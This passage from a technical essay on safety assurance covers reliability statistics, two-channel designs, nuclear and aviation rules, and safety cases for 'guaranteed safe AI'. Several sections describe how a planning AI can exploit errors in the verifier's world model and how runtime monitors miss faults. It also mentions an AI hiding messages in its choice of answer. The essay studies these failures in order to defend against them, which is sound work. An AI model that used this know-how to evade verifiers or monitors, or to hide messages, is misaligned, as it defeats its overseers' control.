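Over a long enough period, a faulty system will almost certainly fail, so the bound falls back to the 0.9 that the assessor started with. That is very useful to a car maker deciding whether to expect a recall, but far too weak to meet a tolerance of one in a million.

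The bound is more useful over short periods. If the doubt about perfection is one in ten, the worst-case chance of a failure in the year after T clean years is about 0.04/T when T is large. Getting this down to one in a million takes about 39,000 clean years, compared with a million for an assessor with no prior belief. It takes about 370 clean years if the doubt is one in a thousand, and four if it is one in 100,000. Testing therefore becomes practical only once the assessor has very strong grounds for believing in the model. As with direct testing, these are years of the whole deployment. The calculation also assumes that the surroundings stay the same, but a model that is right today may be wrong after people or technology change.

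### Priors that look cautious

An assessor can easily choose a prior belief that seems pessimistic but isn't. For example, the assessor might say that if the system has a fault, every probability of failure per demand between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This implies that a faulty system fails on half of its demands on average. But a thousand demands without a failure rule out nearly all of those probabilities. Starting from a 0.9 probability of perfection, this assessor would then put the chance of a failure in the next thousand demands at about one in 18,000, while the worst-case figure is one in 38. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore warn against this prior.

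The worst case also depends on what the assessor is estimating. A clean test can lower the estimated probability of failure in the near future, but it hardly helps to distinguish a perfect system from one that fails extremely rarely. The most pessimistic probability of perfection after a clean test was so low that Zhao and colleagues considered it of little practical interest. They suggest that, before seeing the test results, the assessor should rule out any prior beliefs that seem unreasonable.

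Conservative Bayesian inference can also show when an informal safety margin is too small. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, examine an argument they had met in practice. An expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and so treats it as certain that it fails less than once in a thousand. If the expert's claim is y and the doubt about it is x, the worst-case probability of failure on a demand is

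x + y − xy.

With x at 0.01 and y at 0.00001, the result is just over one in a hundred, ten times the supposedly cautious figure. The doubt accounts for nearly all of it, as doubt about the argument did in Ord and colleagues' example.

A single failure disproves a claim that a product is perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage because it matches what engineers do when a supposedly faultless product fails. They take it out of service, find the cause and start again with what is effectively a new product. This procedure is reasonable if the harm from the first failure is tolerable.

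### A tested channel beside a verified one

Designers can use two systems so that neither has to be perfect. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler secondary one that uses no software. Either can shut down the reactor. Littlewood worked on assessing this arrangement in the early 1990s, which led to the analysis in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012).

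Suppose tests show that a complicated channel, A, fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, and engineers have verified a simple channel, B, thoroughly enough that its chance of being imperfect is one in a thousand. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, which can't happen if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume that it fails whenever A does. The probability that the system fails on a given demand is then at most the probability that A fails on that demand and B is imperfect.

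B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Once the two probabilities are known, learning that A has failed on a particular demand doesn't make it more likely that B is imperfect. An assessor can therefore multiply them:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

An assessor can't multiply the failure probabilities of two channels that are merely reliable, because a difficult input may cause both to fail. Testing the whole system directly to show a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁷, with 99% confidence, would take about 46 million tests without a failure, while showing at most 10⁻⁴ for channel A takes about 46,000.

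The result is a probability per demand. At ten demands a year, it just meets a tolerance of one in a million per year. At 10,000 demands a year, channel A is likely to fail at least once, and the yearly risk rises to about six in 10,000. It can't exceed one in a thousand, because that is the chance that B is imperfect.

The multiplication depends on several conditions. Each channel must be able to make the system safe on its own. The tests of channel A must resemble real demands, and the testers must be able to recognise a wrong answer. "Perfect" must mean that channel B never fails dangerously. A valid proof does not guarantee this, because the specification may be wrong. The assessor's doubts about A and B must not have a common source.

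That last condition is hard to meet, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of a fault common to both channels. The bound becomes approximately

C + (probability that A fails) × (probability that B is imperfect).

In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, channel A fails on one demand in a thousand, and channel B has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two channel figures gives another 10⁻⁵, so the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both figures to 10⁻⁴ would cut their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵ because of C.

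*Modeling the probability of failure on demand…*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail but only extremely rarely. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, by Burns and Littlewood, applied the analysis to computers that must finish each task by a deadline. The designers of one channel measure how long its tasks take, and the designers of the other calculate a limit mathematically. Burns and Littlewood argue that doubts about these two methods are independent. But if the deadline is too late to keep an aircraft stable, both channels can meet it and the aircraft can still crash.

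### When both channels share one picture of the world

In guaranteed safe AI, the tested AI would be channel A, and channel B would be a verified gatekeeper that allows an action only if it can prove the action safe in the world model. If the AI plans with the gatekeeper's model, or if the AI and the model come from the same data, anything missing from one is probably missing from the other. The AI may then choose a harmful action because the model leaves out the harm, and the gatekeeper will approve it for the same reason.

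This belongs in the term C. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the shared model has a dangerous omission. On the very pessimistic assumption that an omission would make both channels fail on every demand, the bound would be about 10⁻³, ten thousand times the product of the two channels. If the omission mattered on only one demand in a thousand, the shared fault would contribute 10⁻⁶, still ten times the product.

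Littlewood and Rushby say that perfection is the wrong idea for the properties that a device checks when it monitors another, because these are "internal models of an external reality" and work better in some cases than in others. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as its designers required. A gatekeeper whose model is usually accurate has the same weakness. Whether it fails depends on the situation, so an assessor has to treat it as a second reliable channel and can no longer multiply the two channels' probabilities.

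Soundness avoids this problem because a model either allows everything that really happens in its domain or it doesn't, so an assessor can give its soundness a probability, as with perfection. The two-channel result therefore favours gatekeepers that use cautious limits, such as a maximum temperature or a list of permitted DNA sequences, over those that use detailed predictions.

Designers can also make C smaller by keeping the channels apart. The gatekeeper could have its own sensors and take its limits from established science instead of the AI's training data. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry while others still held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its output unless both main fuel computers had failed. They suggest a monitor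 that checks how fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have given an earlier warning. Separate designers can still make the same mistake, as the experiments with many versions of a program showed.

### Limits on claims for nuclear software

Regulators have to decide whether to license systems before researchers have settled these questions. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does so partly by limiting how much reliability anyone may claim. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), keeps the long-standing British limit for any single computer-based safety system, which is a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. Without a sufficiently strong justification, an operator can claim a failure probability no better than about 0.3.

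For a strong claim, the operator must show that the developers followed excellent practice from specification to final testing, and an independent team must examine the finished product. If that team finds many faults, fixing them isn't enough, because they cast doubt on the whole development process. ONR also recommends statistical testing, with inputs chosen at random in the proportions expected in service. It gives a figure of 46,000 tests without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure is no higher than 10⁻⁴.

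Sizewell B shows how a cap affects a design. Its protection systems together had to fail on no more than one demand in ten million. The software-based system was originally required to fail on no more than one in 10,000, but according to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure. The assessors reduced the claim to one in 1,000 and made a stronger claim for the simple hardware system. Extensive statistical testing after the reactor was licensed supported the reduced figure.

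ONR says it remains an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer-based systems fail independently. Where one such system isn't enough, it expects the second to be simple hardware, so an AI with a software gatekeeper would not meet this expectation. Under the nuclear rule, the developer could claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand at best for the pair. That would meet a tolerance of one in a million per year only if dangerous situations arose no more than once a century.

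In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and said it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system. The limit depends on the available evidence, and it can change as methods improve. A protection system with a few lines of code and an air traffic control network, for example, offer very different opportunities to collect evidence.

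### Aviation's reliance on process

Aviation regulators set a much stricter target, but for software they rely on development assurance instead of a measured failure rate. Under their guidelines (DO-178B in the version these researchers discuss), the most critical software has to go through the most demanding process. The committee behind the guidelines looked for a way to estimate the probability of remaining errors but found the available methods not trustworthy enough, so it left numbers out.

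In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini harshly criticised the regulators for requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody could demonstrate it, and then accepting some other, insufficient method. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, has argued more charitably that the process makes sense as a way to collect evidence that the software is perfect, and Zhao and colleagues adopt this interpretation. Strigini and Povyakalo add that 90% confidence that the software is perfect would by itself satisfy the requirement that a catastrophic failure is "not anticipated" during the life of an aircraft type. But they doubt that the public would accept this without some evidence that even faulty software would rarely fail.

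By 2013, the Airbus A320 and its sister models had made about 80 million flights, apparently without a critical failure of their flight control systems. At a little under two hours per flight, that is around 150 million hours. Even if all the software versions are treated as one, the 3/T rule gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, about twenty times the usual target of 10⁻⁹. An assessor who began with a 0.9 probability of perfection could now expect another 150 million hours without a critical failure, with a probability of at least 97.4%. These twenty-five years of operation therefore support continued flying, but they don't confirm that the failure rate meets the 10⁻⁹ target.

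Some aviation authorities have also had doubts about relying on process. Littlewood and Rushby cite a position paper by experts from certification authorities in the Americas and Europe, who recommended additional protection such as a second, different implementation. The guidelines also let designers meet the highest level with a less rigorously developed main system if a monitor developed to that level checks it.

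### Building confidence in stages

Developers of self-driving cars can't wait for a complete safety demonstration either, and some researchers suggest that early operation should supply part of it. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, would allow cars onto the road once their expected safety is acceptable, even if that estimate is uncertain. The developer would then have to reduce the uncertainty quickly, using feedback from operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes Bishop and colleagues' version of this, called "confidence bootstrapping". The fleet starts small, and conservative Bayesian inference determines how much further operation its clean record justifies.

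The table above shows why this works. If each stage is a tenth as long as the whole clean record before it, a 0.9 probability of perfection keeps the worst-case chance of failure in that stage below 0.4%. Each clean stage adds to the record and so allows a longer one next. The developer still faces a chance of up to 10% that the system has a fault that will eventually show up, but staging makes any such fault more likely to appear while few cars are on the road.

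This is valuable when a failure means a single car crash. It helps much less when a first failure could kill more than a hundred people, because a small deployment of such an AI may do as much damage as a large one. Early stages would then be safe only if the AI had less power, for example fewer permissions or a smaller supply of dangerous materials. But a clean record under those restrictions is weaker evidence about what happens once the developer lifts them.

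Evidence from one stage is difficult to carry over to the next, even for cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and an assessor who is 80% confident that a new version is at least as safe. In one case, where the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, the new version needs significantly more testing despite this record. The assessor had good reasons to think the old version met its safety goal, but has only a weaker belief about the new version, that it is no worse than the old one.

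In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a car moves to new surroundings and completes 200 scenarios there without a failure. With no record from the old surroundings, the assessor's conservative confidence in its safety is 84.4%. A record of 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old surroundings raises this to 89.9%. More of them would add very little, because the assessor's prior beliefs, including how far the old surroundings are a guide to the new ones, limit how high the confidence can go. An AI developer who releases a new model every few months would face this problem with each release.

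### Safety cases for AI

Developers can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It begins with the accidents that must not happen and how often society could tolerate each one. It then divides the overall claim into smaller ones, such as claims about the sensors or software, until direct evidence supports each one. NCC Group (2026), a cybersecurity company, says such cases are meant to show how far people can rely on a claim about a system's dependability.

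A safety case for guaranteed safe AI would include the proof, the evidence that the world model is sound, and the evidence that the hardware matches its description. The doubts about these would add up. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule for two-channel systems, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that channel A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that channel B's chance of imperfection is below one in 10,000, the assessor can be 85% confident that the system's chance of failing on a given demand is below one in 100 million.

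Nuclear regulators have begun to try out safety cases for AI. In an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project, experts from across the nuclear field wrote a mock case for an AI that monitors power plants in real time (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, 2026). In the UK, ONR (2026) completed a seven-month project in which regulators and companies explored how to assure AI for computer vision and data classification. The consultancy Adelard has also written two research reports for ONR, one on the safety of AI technologies and one setting out a route map for regulating them. These projects involve narrow tasks in a heavily protected industry, where other systems can shut down the plant if the AI makes a mistake. An AI that plans its own actions in the wider world would have far less protection.

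### Whether combined evidence closes the gap

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that comes from a team with an excellent record and also passes a long test. Together, the two kinds of evidence should make an assessor only slightly more confident in the program than either would alone. The record supports only a moderate prior belief, and a test of feasible length can't turn that into confidence at the level of one in a billion. They expected better ways of combining evidence to slightly raise the level that assessors can certify.

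They revisited the question in 2011 and found that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but other doubts had become more important, such as whether the test equipment recognised every failure. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor could fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a limit a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's. They said that the main change if they rewrote the 1993 paper would probably be more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim.

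*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) also offers only a partial solution. It recommends pairing a car's machine-learning system with a simpler safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This pairing justifies stronger prior beliefs, which allow Bayesian inference to give enough confidence when the requirements are not too extreme.

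When a system cannot be shown to meet its safety requirement, Littlewood and Strigini think society can honestly either decide not to use it or accept a less demanding requirement, at least for the early years of operation. They regard accepting a weaker requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and would rather people made it openly than have engineers overstate the evidence to meet the original figure.

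## Whether a planning AI seeks out the model's errors

An assessor can only measure how often a world model is wrong on a sample of situations, usually ones that arise in ordinary operation. But an AI that plans ahead chooses which situations it gets into. If its plans tend to lead to situations where the model is wrong, the error rate in service can be far higher than the measured one.

On the pessimistic view, a planning AI seeks out the model's errors, so the estimate of three million years of validation is too low. Advocates of a sound model reply that how hard the AI searches doesn't matter, because a sound model contains no dangerous errors to find. Assessors who combine proof with tests also have this problem, because they assume in their calculations that service resembles the test, and a better planner can make that assumption false even if nothing else changes.

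### One bad plan in a million

Suppose a verifier wrongly certifies one random plan in a million as safe. If the AI searches through a million plans, the chance that at least one is wrongly certified is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With ten million plans, a wrong certification is almost certain.

Suppose one in a million of the plans a verifier approves is unsafe. An AI may consider many approved plans, but it carries out only one. If the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to how good a plan looks, the chance that the best-looking plan is unsafe is still one in a million. But often the same error makes a plan look both safer and better. For example, a model that leaves out overheating will lead the verifier to approve running a pump too fast, and will also overestimate the pump's output.

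Even a modest error in favor of bad plans can make the AI much more likely to pick one. Suppose the plans' scores follow a normal distribution and the error adds one standard deviation to a bad plan's score. The best-scoring of a million plans is then about 80 times as likely to be bad as a plan chosen at random. If the error adds five standard deviations, the AI has about a 40% chance of picking a bad plan.

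Selecting plans by score can also raise the risk when the error doesn't affect the score. Suppose one ordinary plan in a thousand is dangerous and the verifier misses one dangerous plan in a thousand, so that again one plan in a million is dangerous and passes. If cutting corners saves money, perhaps half of the most profitable plans are dangerous. About one in a thousand of the profitable plans that pass will then be dangerous, even though the verifier still misses only one dangerous plan in a thousand.

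### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts know a milder form of this problem. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average. In their example, which the online article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options all have a true value of zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. By the same calculation, it is about 2 with 30 options and nearly 5 with a million.

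Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand. If the options' true values vary as much as the errors do, the analyst should move each estimate halfway towards that expectation. This works if the analyst knows how large the errors are, but probably nobody has measured them for a planner's most unusual plans.

Good accuracy on test data doesn't remove the winner's curse. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They built the data so that no assignment method could do better than chance. They still got an estimated gain of around 60% from a published method that uses a model both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit. Studies of real refugees had reported gains of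 22% to 75%.

Bastani and colleagues also prove that the curse can persist when one model chooses the policy and a separately trained model evaluates it, because both models can have a bias that is small on past decisions but large on the new policy's decisions. It is safer to evaluate the policy using only past cases in which the actual decision matched the policy's, weighted suitably. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the refugee teams showed that its gains were real using a method that didn't rely on a model. The curse makes a model's estimates of a plan's benefits unreliable, but the chosen plan may still be good.

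Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim at it, describes a more serious version of this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues apply it to safety specifications. A simple stand-in for harm may track real harm in normal situations but stop tracking it once an AI optimises against the stand-in, so an AI that plans well may need a very accurate specification.

World models have the same weakness, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to how they perform in reality. When policies can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable, except in special cases such as a model that happens to rank all the policies correctly. The paper also proves that any such misranking could arise in a correct model with a faulty measure of success,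 which ties the result to Goodhart's law.

That theorem allows the misranking to be tiny, and it doesn't imply that a planner will find it. A second result limits its size. If the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ in total-variation distance, and the AI plans about H steps ahead, the misranking is at most about δH². With δ at one in a million and H at a thousand, the limit is about one unit of reward out of a possible thousand. But δ is the largest error across all states and actions, including those no tester has tried.

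*Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026), a paper on planning in organisations, includes a simpler bound with the same requirement. If the estimated value of every plan is within ε of its true value, the best-looking plan is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the best-looking plan may be overrated by ε and the best one underrated by ε. A faster search doesn't reduce ε. The paper also warns that such a bound "cannot be inferred from an average validation error alone".

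### Robots trained in faulty simulators

Roboticists have dealt with this problem for decades, because training in simulation costs less than training on real robots, which can break. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) explain that a learning program will use any flaw in the simulated physics that raises its score, and that the resulting behaviour can damage the robot. They show that the best policy's simulated score is too high on average even if the errors in masses and friction are unbiased, which is another instance of the optimiser's curse.

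To remedy this, they varied those quantities at random during training and stopped once an estimate of the remaining bias was small enough. Policies trained this way worked on two real balancing machines without further training. The method assumes that the real machine lies within the range of the simulated ones, so it doesn't protect against a mechanism that every simulation leaves out.

Many robots now train in world models that a neural network has learned from data. *RENEW* (2026) calls exploitation of the model's errors the "central vulnerability" of this approach. In several comparison runs in *PlayWorld* (2026), policies partly collapsed into actions that made little sense in reality but earned a high reward in the model. Such policies can appear to improve in the model while their real success rate falls. *PlayWorld* countered this by training the model on much more varied data,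 which the robots collected by playing with objects on their own.

### When more search makes plans worse

The clearest measurements of how exploitation grows with search come from *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), a study of published world models that predict the result of a sequence of actions. The planner tries 300 sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, generates 300 more that resemble those, and repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every round to see whether it worked.

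In one task, an agent has to get through a door in a wall. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, so the planner rated its plans more highly even as they succeeded less often. After 30 rounds, it failed on 52% of the problems it had solved at some earlier point.

Tian and colleagues traced most of these failures to a mistake in the training data. The agent moved twice as far per action in the recorded images as in the recorded positions, and the model learned both rates. Its error on validation data looked normal, but the planner found actions that exploited the inconsistency. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 82%.

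The effect varied a lot across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Replanning after each partial attempt helped. On the wall task, a standard procedure that stops each search after ten rounds and allows a second plan succeeded 88% of the time.

Two other studies found little sign of exploitation. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual rewards differed only slightly on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners, which all overestimated their rewards by similar amounts, around 2 units, or about 2.5 when they planned further ahead. A more sophisticated planner that combined two search methods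 exploited the model no more than simple sampling did.

A planner's tendency to exploit a model therefore depends on where the model's errors are and how far the planner searches. Longer search is only a rough stand-in for greater intelligence, because a more capable AI might recognise and avoid suspicious predictions, or might find errors that random sampling would miss. All these experiments used learned models that nobody had proved sound, and they measured failures in percentages, so they can't establish how often a planner would defeat a carefully bounded model. But they show that a normal validation error is poor evidence of a model's accuracy on the plans an optimiser will choose.

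### A sound model leaves nothing to exploit

A proof against a sound model also holds in reality, so the AI can search any number of plans without finding one that is wrongly certified. This is the best reply to the worry that searching selects for plans that exploit the model's errors, and another reason to prefer cautious limits to detailed predictions.

The reply works only if the model is sound everywhere the AI can go. A vehicle's model might assume that road friction never falls below 0.3, when wet leaves make a few quiet lanes more slippery than that. Local drivers avoid those lanes, so measurements from ordinary traffic rarely include them. But a route planner that looks for empty roads may send the vehicle down one every day, so the vehicle would regularly encounter an error that almost never mattered to human drivers.

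Planning can also use up a safety margin. With 20 clear metres ahead, the vehicle at 36 km/h could still stop in time if friction fell slightly below the model's limit of 0.3. But a planner that minimises travel time will drive at the highest speed it can prove safe, which is 39 km/h. The vehicle then needs all 20 metres to stop, and at a friction of 0.29 it hits whatever is in front of it. Engineers can build a margin into the specification, but the planner will then drive up to the new limit, so the margin has to be large enough for a vehicle that is always at that limit.

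### Limiting what the AI can choose

Under Ammann's uniqueness rule, the AI can only give the one answer that meets the specification or decline to answer. Ammann proposes the rule partly to stop an AI from hiding messages in its choice of answer, but it also limits the AI's ability to seek out wrongly certified answers. If one question in a million has such an answer, even a malicious AI can do harm only on those questions, as long as it has no influence over the questions.

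The rule helps much less if the specification asks for the best plan. "The cheapest route that the model certifies as safe" usually has one answer, which is the same route that a search for the cheapest would have found. The specification then determines which route is selected, so the AI's honesty makes no difference.

Ammann's looser rule would limit the entropy of the AI's choice, which is the average amount of information it conveys. If the AI can choose among 1,024 answers (ten bits), and one answer in a million is wrongly certified, the chance that at least one of the available answers is wrongly certified is about one in a thousand. With 20 bits, the AI has about a million answers to choose from, and the chance rises to around 63%. Because entropy is an average, it can also be low even if the AI occasionally gives a harmful answer. An AI that gives one particular harmful answer once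 in a thousand times, and its usual answer otherwise, conveys only about a hundredth of a bit per answer. Designers would need to limit the number of available answers as well as the entropy.

Narrow domains limit the AI's options more directly, but a domain that is narrow at each step can still give a planner far more possible sequences than anyone can test. A controller with 20 switches has about a million settings, and engineers could check them all. If the controller sets the switches ten times in a row and the order matters, there are about 10⁶⁰ sequences.

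When Tian and colleagues restricted each action to the range in the training data, the share of solved problems that the planner went on to lose fell only from 52% to 37% on the wall task. On a task of moving a cube with a robot arm, it stayed at 16% because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. *Back on Track* (2026) uses a tighter restriction, considering only plans close to what the robot's usual policy would do. This makes errors harder to exploit, but it also rules out plans that are better because they are unusual.

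### Whether the error rate can be independent of the policy

In the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, ε is the error rate over the steps the AI takes under the policy being verified, so an ε measured under another policy may not apply.

Suppose an assessor has somehow confirmed, for ordinary operation, the ε of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ that an AI acting once a second would need. Suppose also that all the errors occur in conditions that make up one in a million of the ordinary steps, so the error rate within those conditions is a million times higher, about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A planner that finds the conditions useful and stays in them all year takes 32 million steps there and should expect about one violation. The chance of at least one is about 63%, while the assessor had calculated one in a million.

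More generally, if the new policy meets every kind of situation at most C times as often as the tested one did, its error rate is at most Cε. An assessor who can show that C is no more than ten needs ten times as much evidence as before. Without a limit on C, evidence from ordinary operation doesn't bound the error rate.

One way round this is to assess the policy instead of the model. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, start with records of a safe policy operating in the real world. They give more weight to records in which the safe policy acted as the new one would, and use them to calculate an upper limit on the new policy's average cost before it has acted. With a poor simulator, the test needs more data but is still valid. Nobody may use the test data to train or choose the new policy, because that would bring back the optimiser's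 curse.

The method also needs a limit on the weights, which multiply from step to step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, the record gets a weight of about a million. If the old policy never took some action, the records contain no evidence about it. The method suits gradual improvements to a policy whose average performance matters, but a disaster expected once in a million years is unlikely to appear in the records, and reweighting cannot add it.

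An ε that holds for every policy must bound the worst case across every state the AI can reach and every action it can take there. Engineers can come close to this for random hardware faults, because a planner can't predict them. But the planner may still affect how often they happen, for instance by running a chip hotter to get more work out of it, so the proof has to include the temperature limit within which the engineers measured the fault rate.

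## Whether model errors can be caught during operation

When a planner runs a chip too hot or drives every day down a lane covered in wet leaves, the measured temperatures or stopping distances will usually differ from the world model's predictions. The runtime monitor that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend would compare the two during operation, so it may be possible to step in before any harm occurs. Switching the AI off after an alarm may not be enough, since a moving car with no controller is dangerous, so a fallback controller has to bring the system to a safe state.

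Hatfield-Dodds thinks planning for monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. However, the guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks whether the condition holds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives monitoring the same role for learned controllers, which may act only while the assumptions behind them hold. This resolves the logical objection, but Hatfield-Dodds is still partly right in practice, because a developer who needs a monitor can promise only a probability of safety, which depends on how well the monitor and the backup work.

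### Deriving a monitor from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive a monitor from a verified model. Its main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, water flows in or out at no more than one litre per second, and a controller measures the level and resets the flow at least every two seconds. In the model, the level changes by the flow multiplied by the time elapsed. The controller may choose any inflow up to the remaining space divided by two seconds. With 99 litres in the tank, the limit is half a litre per second, which would just fill the tank in two seconds. A tank that behaves like the model provably never overflows.

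The real tank may have a faulty valve, and the real controller may run software that nobody has verified. An alarm that sounds when the level passes 100 litres would be useless, because the tank would already have overflowed. ModelPlex produces three earlier checks:

- The controller monitor examines each command before it reaches the valves. If the controller asks for one litre per second with 99 litres in the tank, the monitor substitutes a command that engineers have proved safe.
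- The model monitor compares each measurement with the previous one. If the model can't get from the first to the second, because the level rose too fast or more than two seconds passed, the proof no longer applies and a fallback controller takes over.
- The prediction monitor checks whether a command would stay safe until the next measurement even if the real flow differed from the model's by some stated amount.

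The third check is needed because the model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. If the valve lets in 10% more water than it should, the permitted flow of 0.5 litres per second raises the level to 100.1 litres before the next measurement. A prediction monitor with a 10% tolerance would have allowed only about 0.45 litres per second.

A theorem prover derives these checks in advance. For the model monitor, it starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the previous state to the current one, and simplifies this to arithmetic that a computer can evaluate in every cycle. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if every successive pair of states passes the check, the system has stayed safe. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) turned such monitors into verified machine code and ran them on ordinary robot hardware.

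But no monitor can guarantee safety if the real system may depart from the model by any amount between two measurements, so the prediction monitor still needs a limit on the deviation. For the tank, engineers now only have to assume that the real flow never exceeds the modelled flow by more than 10% within two seconds. This is a much weaker assumption than that the model is always accurate, but someone still has to justify it.

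### Noisy sensors and wrong odds

Real measurements never match a model exactly, so a monitor with no tolerance would raise false alarms constantly. With too much tolerance, it misses slow changes. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives the example of an aircraft that measures another's speed with an error of up to 0.1, so two readings of a constant speed can differ by up to 0.2. A monitor that compares only successive readings misses a drift in speed for two readings and raises an alarm at the third, when there is a larger jump. A monitor that tracks the range of speeds consistent with all the readings so far would catch the drift earlier.

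In simulations, the monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect. With sensor error, about 6% of the steps that the water-tank monitor passed were violations, and it raised a false alarm on about 7% of the steps that fit the model. These figures assume that the sensors work to specification. A broken sensor that reports plausible values can mislead the monitor for as long as it stays broken.

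Models with probabilities need a statistical test. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that it is uninformative to monitor a single model learned from data, because such a model is almost certainly slightly wrong and the alarm ought to sound every time. It is more useful to monitor a model that allows a range of probabilities, and to raise an alarm only when the observations differ significantly from all of them. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) develops similar monitors that have to reach a verdict from partial observations. ("Alignment" there means the fit between a model and a system.)

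It can take a long time to detect that a model's probabilities are wrong. The pump, for example, fails once in 1,000 starts when the model predicts once in 10,000. A monitor could compare the model with a rival that uses the higher rate, and raise an alarm when the record is a thousand times more likely under the rival. The chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most one in a thousand if the model is right. If the rival is right, the alarm typically comes after about 5,000 starts, by which time the pump has failed about five times. Five pump failures may be acceptable, but if the model has underestimated the odds of a catastrophe, several catastrophes would have to happen before the monitor raised an alarm.

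### Keeping the system recoverable

An alarm helps only if something can still be done. The usual design is the simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified one, and a switch between them. The capable controller may do anything as long as the simple one can still recover the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground, whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

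Verifying the backup in advance can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this by checking a specific backup plan at every step:

1. The capable controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere the system can stay safely forever, such as parked at the side of the road.
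3. A decision module checks the plan against a model of the system, including every disturbance the model allows.
4. If the plan passes, the system carries out its first command and stores the rest. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

If the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one, because the decision module only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan. Neither controller has to be reliable. In a simulation of F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks alone steered two aircraft into a collision. With this architecture, 15 aircraft crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

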